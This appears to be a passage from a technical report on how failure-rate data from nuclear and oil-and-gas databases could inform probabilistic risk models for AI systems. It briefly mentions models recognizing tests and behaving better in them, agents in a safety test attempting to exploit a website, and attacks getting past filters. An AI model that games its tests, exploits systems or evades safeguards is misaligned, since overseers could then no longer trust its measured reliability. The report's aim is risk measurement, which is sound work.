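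The data in the latest handbook are also old. A library catalog entry for OREDA (2015) gives the collection period as 2000–2009. Members and subscribers can get newer data online, but no database can supply a long record for new technology. This will be a particular problem for the lower-carbon equipment that OREDA has recently added.

Data quality depends on the companies, whose staff or contractors collect the records. Some companies transfer data automatically from their maintenance systems. The project manager can reject an incomplete record but is unlikely to notice a failure that nobody entered.

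The usual analysis also assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Cunha criticizes. The pump with 21 failures had 13 in its first 10,000 recorded hours and eight in the next 26,000. Its later rate was about 308 per million hours, well below the constant-rate estimate of 513. Cunha instead uses a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to rise or fall with time.

OREDA describes its data as covering equipment in normal operation, and much of that equipment is past its early life. An average failure rate from such equipment could be too low for a new machine that still has manufacturing or installation faults, or for one that is wearing out.

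### IOGP's voluntary event counts

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) runs a less demanding scheme that attracts many more contributors. It has collected safety data from its members since 1985 and removes company names before publication, according to its *Safety data reporting user guide* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and 52 companies contributed 2023 data on process safety events, which are mainly unplanned releases of material such as oil or gas.

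IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2024) reports 218 Tier 1 events and 620 less serious Tier 2 events that year, or 0.11 and 0.31 events per million hours worked in drilling and production. These rates are useful for comparing companies or following a trend, but an analyst can't put them in a fault tree, because work hours don't measure how many valves a site has or how long they have been in service. A company that ran the same equipment with half the staff would have twice the rate for the same number of leaks.

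The trend can also mislead. Tier 1 events rose from 182 in 2022 to 218 in 2023, but the rate per work hour fell slightly because work hours grew by 28 percent. The number of contributing companies also rose, from 47 to 52, so part of the change may be due to which companies reported. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) cautions that the voluntary data do not necessarily represent the whole industry.

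Frost (2026) points out in *Monthly Reflections June 2026* that IOGP, unlike OREDA, gives the public free access to its data, including descriptions of individual accidents. But companies submit the descriptions separately from the counts and do not provide one for every Tier 1 event, so an outside analyst cannot match the two.

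## What existing records of AI failures can and cannot support

Most public records of AI failures resemble IOGP's accident descriptions. They describe what went wrong, but not how much use the failures came from. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count combines three quantities:

**recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded**

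If use of AI systems triples, failures per use fall by half, and the press reports twice as large a share of failures, the number of reported failures triples even though the systems have become twice as reliable. A risk model needs the number of failures per use, which an analyst can't calculate from reported failures without estimating how much the systems are used and what share of failures the press reports.

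### Public incident collections

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database represents "public incidents", meaning incidents that the popular or research press covered, because no law required companies to report failures.

The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because Atherton searched its local press after seeing reports of fake election videos. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. By mid-November, the numbering on the AI Incident Database home page had risen from 1,618 to 1,828. Editors were therefore adding about 60 incidents a month, up from about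 50, but the increase could reflect more failures, more news coverage or more editing.

The entries also differ greatly in size. One covers a woman who reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam, and another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe cases with no natural unit for counting in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families over an unclear period, so an editor could record one incident or one for every family.

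The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automated. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event. The same page gives the average number of incidents and hazards as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

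The OECD monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026, and according to its website, these had fallen as a share of all AI news. An OECD talk that January, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), described the share as stable. The share measures incidents and hazards relative to news coverage rather than use of AI, so a wave of news about product launches would lower it without making any system safer.

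*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It cautions that none of its counts estimates how common failures are. One research site supplies the largest share of the records, and companies that disclose more look worse. Successful safeguards rarely appear in the registry.

Statistical corrections can help with some of these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes adjusting for late reports, using Google searches to track public attention, and dividing by a stand-in for exposure. But an adjustment for late reports can't account for failures that nobody ever reports. For PRA, the collections are more useful for finding the basic events that belong in a fault tree than for assigning probabilities to them.

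### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reports should be less dependent on news coverage. The main rules differ in what they cover and when they apply:

| Rule | What companies must report | Status in December 2026 | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Most high-risk duties postponed to December 2, 2027 | No duty to publish |
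| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few leading developers | Took effect in January 2026 | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar events at a few leading developers | Starts in 2027 | No duty to publish |
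| US federal crash-reporting order | Certain crashes involving automated driving | Issued in 2021, amended in 2025 | Public, with some details withheld |

The EU dates come from Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The EU reports may describe causes in detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU code of practice that commits developers to describe the chain of events and analyze its root cause. Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required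 to combine the two sets. They also criticize the definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious.

The NRC can turn licensee event reports into frequencies because plants also report their operating hours. The AI Act and the code of practice require some developers to monitor their systems after release, which could produce similar exposure data, but neither specifies how to analyze the results. The US crash reports lack exposure data because the order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drove.

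### Self-driving tests in California

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report miles driven and disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. These figures are among the datasets in DR-AIR, a public repository that Zheng, Clark and colleagues set up because companies seldom share reliability data (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025). The repository also contains data from attacks on image classifiers and simulated errors in cars' perception systems, but nothing on AI agents.

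In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analyzed 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. In the table, the mileage is calculated from the other figures, and the monthly change is the estimated trend in disengagements per mile.

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
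| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues used a Poisson model, the usual model for counts of independent events. For each company:

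**expected disengagements in a month = miles × exp(α + β × month)**

Here α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. For Waymo, β is −0.021, and exp(−0.021) is 0.979, so the rate fell by an estimated 2.1 percent a month. If that trend were real, the rate would have dropped by 38 percent over the two years.

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of each month's count equals its expected value. To check this, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected count for each month, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The dispersion is this total divided by the number of months minus two, because the model has two estimated parameters. A value near 1 fits the assumption, as at Cruise and Zoox. The variance was about twice what the model predicts at Waymo and about three times at Pony AI, perhaps because the companies changed their routes or fleets.

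Extra variation makes a trend less certain. Waymo's estimate of −0.021 has a standard error of 0.011 under the Poisson model, so chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 6 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of the dispersion:

**0.011 × √2.03 = 0.016**

The chance rises to about 19 percent, and the 95 percent range for Waymo's monthly trend runs from a 5 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. The estimate hasn't changed, but the data no longer provide good evidence that Waymo improved. Cruise's and Pony AI's improvements remain clear after the same correction.

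An analyst who uses Waymo's 224 disengagements to set a prior also has to apply the correction, dividing both the events and the miles by 2.03. The 224 disengagements would then count as only about 110 independent ones.

With failures and exposure from several companies, an analyst can build a generic prior. Applying OREDA's method for combining installations to these four companies gives roughly gamma(5.0, 20), with exposure in thousands of miles. The mean is 0.25 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.10 and 0.46. Waymo's rate is below that range and Zoox's is above it, so four companies are too few to describe the industry's spread well.

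These figures describe old systems that still had human test drivers, and a disengagement is not a crash. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. For current cars, Waymo compared its injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with those of comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo found 82 percent fewer injury crashes for its cars. The comparison covers about 100 times Waymo's mileage in the disengagement data.

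That is enough driving to estimate an injury-crash rate for Waymo's service. The 82 percent figure also depends on the estimate for human drivers, so a PRA should use Waymo's crashes per mile directly. But an injury-crash rate leaves out other failures, such as those on Atherton's list in which Waymo cars reportedly entered a flooded road, light-rail tracks and closed freeway construction zones. An analyst would need a separate rate for each kind of failure and a measure of exposure for each, such as the number of construction zones the cars approached.

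### Developers' tests and usage logs

For chatbots and agents, developers' tests are the most accessible source of data on both failures and attempts. If a model produces 2 harmful outputs in 1,000 test tasks, the Jeffreys prior gives beta(2.5, 998.5), with a mean of 0.0025. That number is hard to apply to ordinary use because outsiders rarely have a record of real use to compare with the tests, such as the one Ma had for diesel generators.

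Test results can also depend on who runs the test and how. Pan and colleagues note that comparisons between agents change with the choice of tasks, the software environment and the judge that scores the answers. They recommend tying each failure rate to a specific version of the test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop were also concerned that models may recognize tests and that developers may game the tests or leave out poor results.

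Usage logs come closer to the exposure data a PRA needs, but developers rarely release them. OpenAI made a partial exception when it published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with survey, traffic and test data to estimate how often chatbots in the United States responded badly to users seeking support over suicide or self-harm.

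| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| **Bad responses per conversation** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

Database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

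Even that claim may be too strong. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rates OpenAI had measured for its own models. The estimated improvement is therefore OpenAI's test result, weighted by monthly chatbot use. OpenAI ran those tests on especially challenging conversations, so applying the results to all relevant conversations probably overstates the number of bad responses. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT.

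Developers could calculate such rates directly by checking a random sample of conversations. For agents, they would also need to log near misses, such as a forbidden command that a filter blocks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) identifies the private audit data of companies that use AI as the most direct source of denominators. Published totals of banned accounts or blocked requests are a poor substitute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these totals rise when a company invests more in detection.

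Logs are least helpful for deliberate misuse because attackers hide their purpose and their failed attempts usually go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether harm per use was rising or falling.

### What AI risk models use instead of a generic table

AI risk modelers have no table like NUREG/CR-6928, so they get most of their probabilities from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly for cyberattacks, that divides an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

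They first estimate each number for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical frequencies and case studies. This baseline resembles generic data from another industry. They then estimate how AI would change each number. Experts are shown a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and told to assume it is the hardest one an attacker's AI can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with that AI. The experts discuss and revise their answers. Murray and colleagues also collect estimates from language models playing the part of experts. They considered using AI incident reports but judged them too scarce.

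To test the review process, researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert could spot altered numbers, but not that the original ones were accurate.

The method fits beta distributions to the experts' answers, which can make the answers look like failure data. An expert who thinks a step has about a 20 percent chance of success, and almost certainly between 8 and 36 percent, might produce beta(4, 16). An analyst would get the same distribution by using 4 successes in 20 recorded attempts as the prior, but here nobody has observed any attempts. The distribution's width depends on how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and the panel on pipe breaks was overconfident even about ordinary facts.

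Dependence between parameters adds further uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and that most current models treat all parameters as independent. If a more capable AI makes several steps of an attack easier at once, multiplying the steps' separate probabilities will understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

Wisakanto and colleagues use risk bands instead of precise probabilities in their PRA framework for AI, which both Murray and Jackson describe. Assessors choose a band for each harm from their analysis of what the system can do and how it could cause harm, and record their assumptions. The framework's suggested formula for likelihood is:

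**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)**

Bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies them. If each of three factors could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Assessors still set the bands by judgment rather than by counting failures.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose something that sounds closer to a generic table, with a prior for each component of an AI system (its training data, hardware and model). The data prior would come from documentation of the data's source, quality and harmful content, and Banerjee and Raju compare it to a film rating. The hardware prior would depend on features such as computing power and memory, and the model prior on properties such as robustness and interpretability.

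Such a prior ranks components by expected risk before anyone has seen them operate. It contains no failure count or measure of exposure, and Banerjee and Raju leave each field to decide how to turn ratings into distributions. The system would then update the priors from its observed behavior.

CENTRY's mathematical guarantees depend on evidence that is currently missing. One guarantee limits the chance that any of the three components exceeds its risk budget over a given number of steps, if the system's probability estimates are accurate to within a known error. If the total limit is 5 percent, split equally across the three components and 100 steps, each component can have at most about a 0.00017 probability of exceeding its budget at each step. Confirming a probability that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 18,000 independent observations in which the component never exceeded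 its budget.

### Which priors are defensible today

A defensible prior needs counts of failures and exposure that use the same definition and come from conditions like those in the risk model. For harmful outputs, a developer can meet that standard for one version of a model by checking a random sample of its conversations. An outside analyst usually has only the developer's test results.

Agents' unauthorized actions are harder to count. In late October 2026, for example, AI agents in a Trajectory Labs safety test interacted with the staff and website of Epoch AI, a research organization, in three events that included attempts to exploit the website. To turn these events into a rate, an analyst would need the number of test runs. A rate for everyday work would also require data on how often agents have the access and opportunity to take such actions.

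The main problem for safeguards is that attackers learn. If one method in 1,000 gets past a filter, a test that tries each method once gives a failure probability of 0.001, but the probability is close to 1 for an attacker who knows that method.

Severe misuse has the least data. Having no AI-assisted biological attacks in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release would rule out only frequencies above about 0.75 a year, at 95 percent confidence.

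| Parameter | Best available numerator | Best available denominator | Defensible prior today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output per task | Harmful outputs in tests or sampled conversations | Test tasks, or conversations in private logs | Yes, for one model version on similar tasks; no industry-wide prior |
| Unauthorized action by an agent | Violations in controlled tests; public incidents supply examples only | Test runs, or tool calls and working hours in private logs | Only for conditions like those in the test |
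| Safeguard failure | Successful attacks in tests | Attempts with each method of attack | Only for known methods, not for attackers who adapt |
| Severe misuse | Few confirmed events | Attackers and attempts, both mostly unknown | No; only a wide range based on expert judgment |

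## How fast generic failure data go out of date

A generic failure rate describes the years its data came from, but analysts use it to estimate risk in later years. The NRC has updated its table of industry averages three times since 2007, which shows how quickly these rates change for nuclear equipment.

| Edition | Years of most component data | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1998–2002 | 5 years |
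| First update | 1998–2010 | 13 years |
| Second update | 1998–2015 | 18 years |
| Third update | 2006–2020 | 15 years |

The NRC created the table because plants had improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. But the first two updates kept 1998 as the starting year, so old records still affected the averages. For the third update, the NRC switched to the latest 15 years of records to reflect recent performance while keeping enough data.

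Even these averages are fairly old. The data's midpoint is mid-2013, and in December 2025 Ma still recommended the 2020 values for PRAs. According to the NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the next update is scheduled for around 2026, with data through 2025.

Some entries in the 2020 update rely on much older sources. Its failure rates for reactor protection equipment come from studies that began with 1984 data and ended in 1995 or 1998. Its frequency for a ruptured reactor vessel, one in ten million years, comes from a 1974 report.

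### Relevant data or more data

A longer period contains more failures, which reduces chance error. But if the failure rate is falling, the older years make the average too high. The table shows both effects for an invented component whose failure rate falls by 3 percent a year. The chance errors are standard deviations, and the failures per year are for the whole industry at today's rate.

| Data period | Excess from old data | Chance error at 9 failures a year | Chance error at 1 failure a year |
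|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 5 years | 8% | 15% | 46% |
| Latest 15 years | 26% | 10% | 29% |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors. For the component with nine failures a year, it is 17 percent with five years of data and 28 percent with 15 years, so the shorter period is better. The longer period is better for the component with one failure a year, because the total error falls from 47 percent with five years of data to 39 percent with 15. A single period for the whole table is therefore a compromise.

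The NRC does vary the period of data it uses for initiating events. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, look for a baseline period that is stable, representative of current conditions and long enough to contain a reasonable number of events. The baseline starts in 2016 for general transients at pressurized water reactors, which are shutdowns that leave the heat-removal systems unaffected. It starts in 1988 for the loss of a vital direct-current power supply, which happened only twice in 33 years.

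Analysts sometimes choose the period of data to suit their statistical model. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* (Ma, 2022) explains that the durations of offsite power losses from 2006 to 2020 did not fit the lognormal distribution used for recovery times, so the NRC used durations from 1997 to 2020, which did. But the same analysis found that power losses had become longer between 1997 and 2020, so the older data probably make recovery look faster than it now is.

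### Tests for a changing rate

Johnson and Ma test whether a baseline is stable by comparing each year's event count with the count expected at a constant rate:

**statistic = sum of (actual events − expected events)² ÷ expected events**

They then repeatedly distribute the same number of events at random over the years, in proportion to reactor operating time. The p-value is the share of these simulations with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A p-value of 0.05 or less is evidence that the rate differed between years.

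For losses of offsite power from 2009 to 2020, the p-value is 0.06, so the baseline narrowly passes. But the test ignores the order of the years. It would give the same result whether the bad years were scattered or all came at the beginning, so it is poor at detecting a steady decline.

A separate trend test, which uses the order of the years, gives a p-value of 0.002 for a decline in offsite power losses from 2013 to 2022. Ma had already reported a decline for 2011 to 2020. The fitted trend falls from 0.049 losses per reactor-year in 2013 to 0.0038 in 2022, compared with a baseline average of 0.029.

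The trend is based on only 17 events, so the low figure for 2022 is not a safe replacement for the average. No losses occurred in 2021 or 2022, but at 95 percent confidence that rules out only rates above about 0.017.

Trends can also stop. Ma found that between 2011 and 2020, emergency power systems became less likely to fail to start. In the later study, covering 2015 to 2024, Ma found no significant trend in starting failures, although failures over a 24-hour mission were still declining. An analyst who had extrapolated the first trend would have predicted too few starting failures.

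Johnson and Ma also check each new year's count against an upper limit that the count should reach no more than 5 percent of the time if the rate has not changed. For general transients at pressurized water reactors, the baseline predicts about 24 events in 2022, and the limit is 64. If the true rate had doubled, the count would have had only about a 2 percent chance of reaching 64. The limit is this high because the calculation uses the spread between individual plants, which is much wider than the uncertainty about the industry's total.

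Choosing the baseline after seeing the data can also make the estimate too low, because a period that looks stable and low may be low only by chance. The baseline for loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam system, starts in 2011 and averages 0.022 events per reactor-year. That rate predicts about four events in 2021 and 2022 combined, but there were seven. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, so this is only a weak sign that the baseline is too low.

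### What changed between the 2015 and 2020 updates

Of about 300 component estimates in the NRC's table, 20 rose and 60 fell by at least 50 percent between the two updates. Many of these changes had little to do with how reliable the equipment was.

| Estimate | 2015 update | 2020 update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steam safety valve does not close, per demand | 0.00012 | 0.0060 | 49 times higher |
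| Service-water pump stops, per million hours | 0.15 | 4.2 | 28 times higher |
| Engine-driven compressor stops after the first hour, per hour | 0.00029 | 0.0078 | 27 times higher |
| Turbine-driven pump stops after the first hour, per hour | 0.0021 | 0.0064 | 3 times higher |
| Air-operated valve leaks internally, per million hours | 0.078 | 0.032 | 59% lower |
| Loss of feedwater, per reactor-year | 0.059 | 0.022 | 63% lower |

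The NRC traced the seven largest increases to changes in method or probable mistakes. Four were for relief and safety valves, where it had stopped counting tests. For service-water pumps, it corrected a rule that had selected the wrong type of failure, and the failure count rose from 2 to 100.

The compressor estimate probably fell rather than rose between 2015 and 2020. The 2015 update listed no failures in 1,735 hours, but analysts found 19 failures when they reran the calculation. The 2015 estimate should therefore have been about 0.011 failures per hour, and the 2020 figure is about 30 percent lower than that.

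The turbine-driven pump estimate tripled even though Ma's trend test found that the failure rate fell between 2011 and 2020. The pooled rate, which is failures divided by hours, rose less, from 0.0021 per hour in the 2015 update to 0.0038 in the 2020 update. Part of the increase in the estimate comes from a change in method. The 2015 estimate treated all plants as having the same rate, while the 2020 estimate uses a wide plant-to-plant distribution with a mean well above the pooled rate.

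Several of the decreases are also weaker evidence than they look. Twelve of the 60 are for large leaks, and the NRC calculates those estimates as a fixed fraction of the small-leak estimates, so they fell automatically when the small-leak estimates did. The estimate for direct-current circuit breakers opening or closing by themselves fell by 60 percent because the data period no longer included the only recorded failure. The estimated frequency of losing all safety-related cooling water from an open system had likewise risen by 154 percent because of one failure.

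The data on air-operated valves are better evidence of a real improvement. The 2015 update counted 104 internal leaks from 1998 to 2015, and the 2020 update counted 35 from 2006 to 2020. Unless analysts reclassified some of the older records between the updates, at most 35 of the 104 leaks happened after 2005. The eight years that the NRC dropped therefore had at least 69 leaks, or about nine a year, compared with about two a year afterward.

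The two updates share ten years of data, so comparing them understates how much failure rates changed. Still, most component estimates changed by less than 50 percent in either direction, so a 15-year-old record is useful for many kinds of nuclear equipment.

### Why AI failure data expire sooner

Developers often replace AI models within months, and a system can change while its model stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, leading a technician to make a mistake even though no single component appears to have failed. A failure rate measured before the procedure became outdated would not include this risk.

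Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as valid only for the configuration tested. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they recommend documenting the change and retesting the affected parts. Changes in who uses the system also matter, because new users may give it harder tasks or try to misuse it.

If a new model is much more capable than the last, the older model's record can be badly misleading even on an identical test. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack and its successor succeeds in all ten. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance of success is 5 percent for the first model and 95 percent for the second. Pooling the two records gives 50 percent, which is wrong for both.

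Measured failure rates can also change quickly. In estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, the rate of bad chatbot responses about suicide or self-harm fell by 45 percent between 2024 and 2025. This drop mostly reflects OpenAI's tests of its own models. The estimated leak rate for air-operated valves fell by a similar proportion, but between updates five years apart.

### Separating versions and detecting changes

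The simplest remedy is to record which version of the model, instructions, tools and safeguards was in use for every task and every failure. An analyst can then calculate a rate for each version and decide later which ones to combine. If the records contain only dates, the analyst can't separate the data from two versions that ran at the same time during a gradual rollout.

Separating failure data by model version leaves less data for each version. If a model fails on one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 250,000 tasks to observe 25 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 20 percent. A service with a million tasks a day would reach 250,000 in six hours. A company with 1,000 tasks a day would need more than eight months, and might have replaced the model by then.

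Developers know when they release a new model, but they may not notice a change in users or in the documents a system retrieves. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection, which checks the record continuously as new data arrive. One common version keeps a running score. If the normal failure rate is 0.00002 per task and the developer wants to detect a tenfold increase, the score after each batch of tasks is:

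**new score = old score + 2.3 × failures − 1.8 × (tasks ÷ 10,000)**

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten, and the 1.8 is the number of extra failures expected in 10,000 tasks at the higher rate. The score resets to zero whenever it would go negative, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen threshold, such as 5. The score usually stays near zero at the normal failure rate. Four failures in 20,000 tasks would raise it by at least 5.6 and set off the alarm.

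A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which Pan and colleagues warn is often untrue of continuous data from AI systems. For example, one user repeating the same request could cause several failures and set off the alarm even if the system has not changed.

### Reliability growth

Reliability-growth models estimate how a failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults. Pan and colleagues suggest applying them to AI by treating retraining, a revised policy or a stricter safeguard as a repair. A widely used model is:

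**expected failures after *t* tasks = *a* × *t*^*b***

The failure rate is constant if *b* is 1 and falls as use accumulates if *b* is less than 1. The current rate is *b* times the average rate so far.

Suppose a system has had 100 failures in its first million tasks and *b* is 0.7. The average rate is 0.0001 failures per task, but the current rate is 0.00007. The model predicts 62 failures in the next million tasks, compared with 100 at a constant rate.

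This works best when developers make many small corrections to the same system. A new model may fix old faults and introduce new ones, so the system's failure rate can suddenly rise. Pan and colleagues suggest including the model version and the document collection in the growth model to allow for such jumps. The analyst would still need data from the new version to estimate the size of the jump.

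A system that updates itself makes this harder, because it can change both its behavior and the way it learns. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update such a system keeps as a new version and retesting it.

### How much weight to give old data

An analyst can also keep the old data but count them for less. The NRC's 15-year period is a simple version of this, since it gives full weight to a failure in 2006 and none to one in 2005. A more flexible method multiplies both the old failures and the old tasks by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

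**failure rate = (*w* × old failures + new failures) ÷ (*w* × old tasks + new tasks)**

Suppose an old model failed 20 times in 1,000,000 tasks and its successor has failed 4 times in 20,000. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and their calculation starts from the Jeffreys prior.

| Weight on old data | Estimated failures per task | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full pooling) | 0.000024 | 0.000017–0.000033 |
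| 10% | 0.00005 | 0.000025–0.000093 |
| 1% | 0.00014 | 0.00006–0.00029 |
| 0% (new data alone) | 0.0002 | 0.00008–0.00042 |

Full pooling gives the narrowest range and is almost certainly wrong. The successor did only 2 percent of the tasks but had 4 of the 24 failures. If the two models had the same failure rate, the chance that the successor would have at least 4 of them would be about 1 in 900.

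Even a weight of 1 percent has a large effect, because it makes the old record count as 10,000 tasks, half as many as the new one. The data do not determine the right weight, so an analyst who chooses it after seeing the estimates can get any answer between 0.000024 and 0.0002.

Past releases could provide a better basis for the choice. The analyst would calculate the ratio of failure rates for each pair of successive versions, take the natural logarithms, and find their standard deviation, *s*, after removing the variation that chance alone would produce. If new versions are as likely to be better as worse, the old record is worth roughly this many failures:

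**equivalent failures = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ old failures + exp(*s*²) − 1)**

If rates typically change by a factor of 1.2 up or down, the 20 old failures count as about 12, a weight of 60 percent. If rates typically change by a factor of three, the old failures count as about 0.4, a weight of 2 percent, and the estimate for the new model is then about 0.00011.

This replaces a guess about one weight with a measurement of past changes, but it still requires some judgment. With only four or five earlier releases, the estimate of *s* would be very uncertain, and the next release might differ more from its predecessor than any earlier one did. Setting the weight before the new data arrive at least prevents the analyst from choosing it to get a preferred answer.

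### What might last longer than a release

Some quantities, such as the spread in failure rates between models from different developers, may change more slowly than the rates themselves. That spread could set the width of a prior for a new model even if the prior's mean were out of date. The self-driving data described earlier show a sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest company rates, but they don't show whether that difference persisted in later systems.

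Even an established program can struggle to measure such a spread. In the nuclear data, the estimated variation between plants for turbine-driven pumps went from none to very large in a single update, although the plants could hardly have changed that much in five years.

The ratio of test failures to failures in real use could be even more helpful, because developers can test a new model before release. If a kind of failure had always been three times as common in use as in tests, they could multiply the new test result by three. But one ratio clearly would not suit every failure in the NRC's valve data. When the NRC stopped counting tests, the estimated probability of a main steam relief valve failing to open became 3.3 times higher. For a main steam safety valve failing to close, it became 49 times higher, and for relief valves failing to close again at boiling water reactors, it fell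 by 84 percent. Chance explains some of the variation, since a few of these estimates include fewer than five failures.

For AI, the ratio could also change with each release. A new model that is better at recognizing tests may behave better in them without being safer in use.

A third possibility is the ratio of severe to minor failures. The NRC estimates the rate of large external leaks from pumps, valves and tanks as 7 percent of the rate of small ones. It has updated the rates for small leaks but kept this fraction from the original table, because large leaks are too rare to estimate separately. A developer could similarly measure how often an agent takes minor unauthorized actions and estimate the rate of serious ones as a fixed fraction of that. But a safeguard that blocks common minor violations might not block rare serious ones, and the fraction would then be too low.

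Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so their tendency to fail together may also last. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, much like generators with a common-cause failure. Those experiments do not show whether the size of the effect stays the same from one model to the next. A developer with records from several past releases could calculate each of these quantities for every release and check whether it varied less than the failure rate.

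## What a shared database of AI failure rates would need

A developer can measure these quantities only for its own models, so an industry-wide prior would need comparable records from several developers. Existing AI collections do not provide them. The design below borrows from the nuclear and oil-and-gas databases. It covers AI agents, whose failures include harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

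### The working parts

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | An action outside the task's written authorization, an output below a written standard, or an unfinished task, each counted separately |
| Severity scale | 0: stopped before any outside effect; 1: outside effect, fully reversed; 2: lasting loss to one user or company; 3: death, serious injury or loss to many |
| System boundary | Separate results for the model, tools, safeguards and human oversight |
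| Exposure counts | Monthly tasks, tool calls and opportunities to fail, for each configuration |
| Configuration record | Versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and document collection |
| Near misses | Every forbidden action that a safeguard or a person stopped |
| Independent coding | Two outside coders for each failure, plus a random sample of tasks with no reported failure |
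| Published distributions | Mean, 5th and 95th percentiles, failure and exposure totals, and the spread between models |
| Rule for use | Risk assessments start from the published distribution, check it against their own record, update it and justify any exception |

Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an AI system recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks for human help. That makes sense for safety, but an agent that always asked for help would never be counted as failing. The database therefore needs to count unfinished tasks separately for risk models that depend on the agent completing its work.

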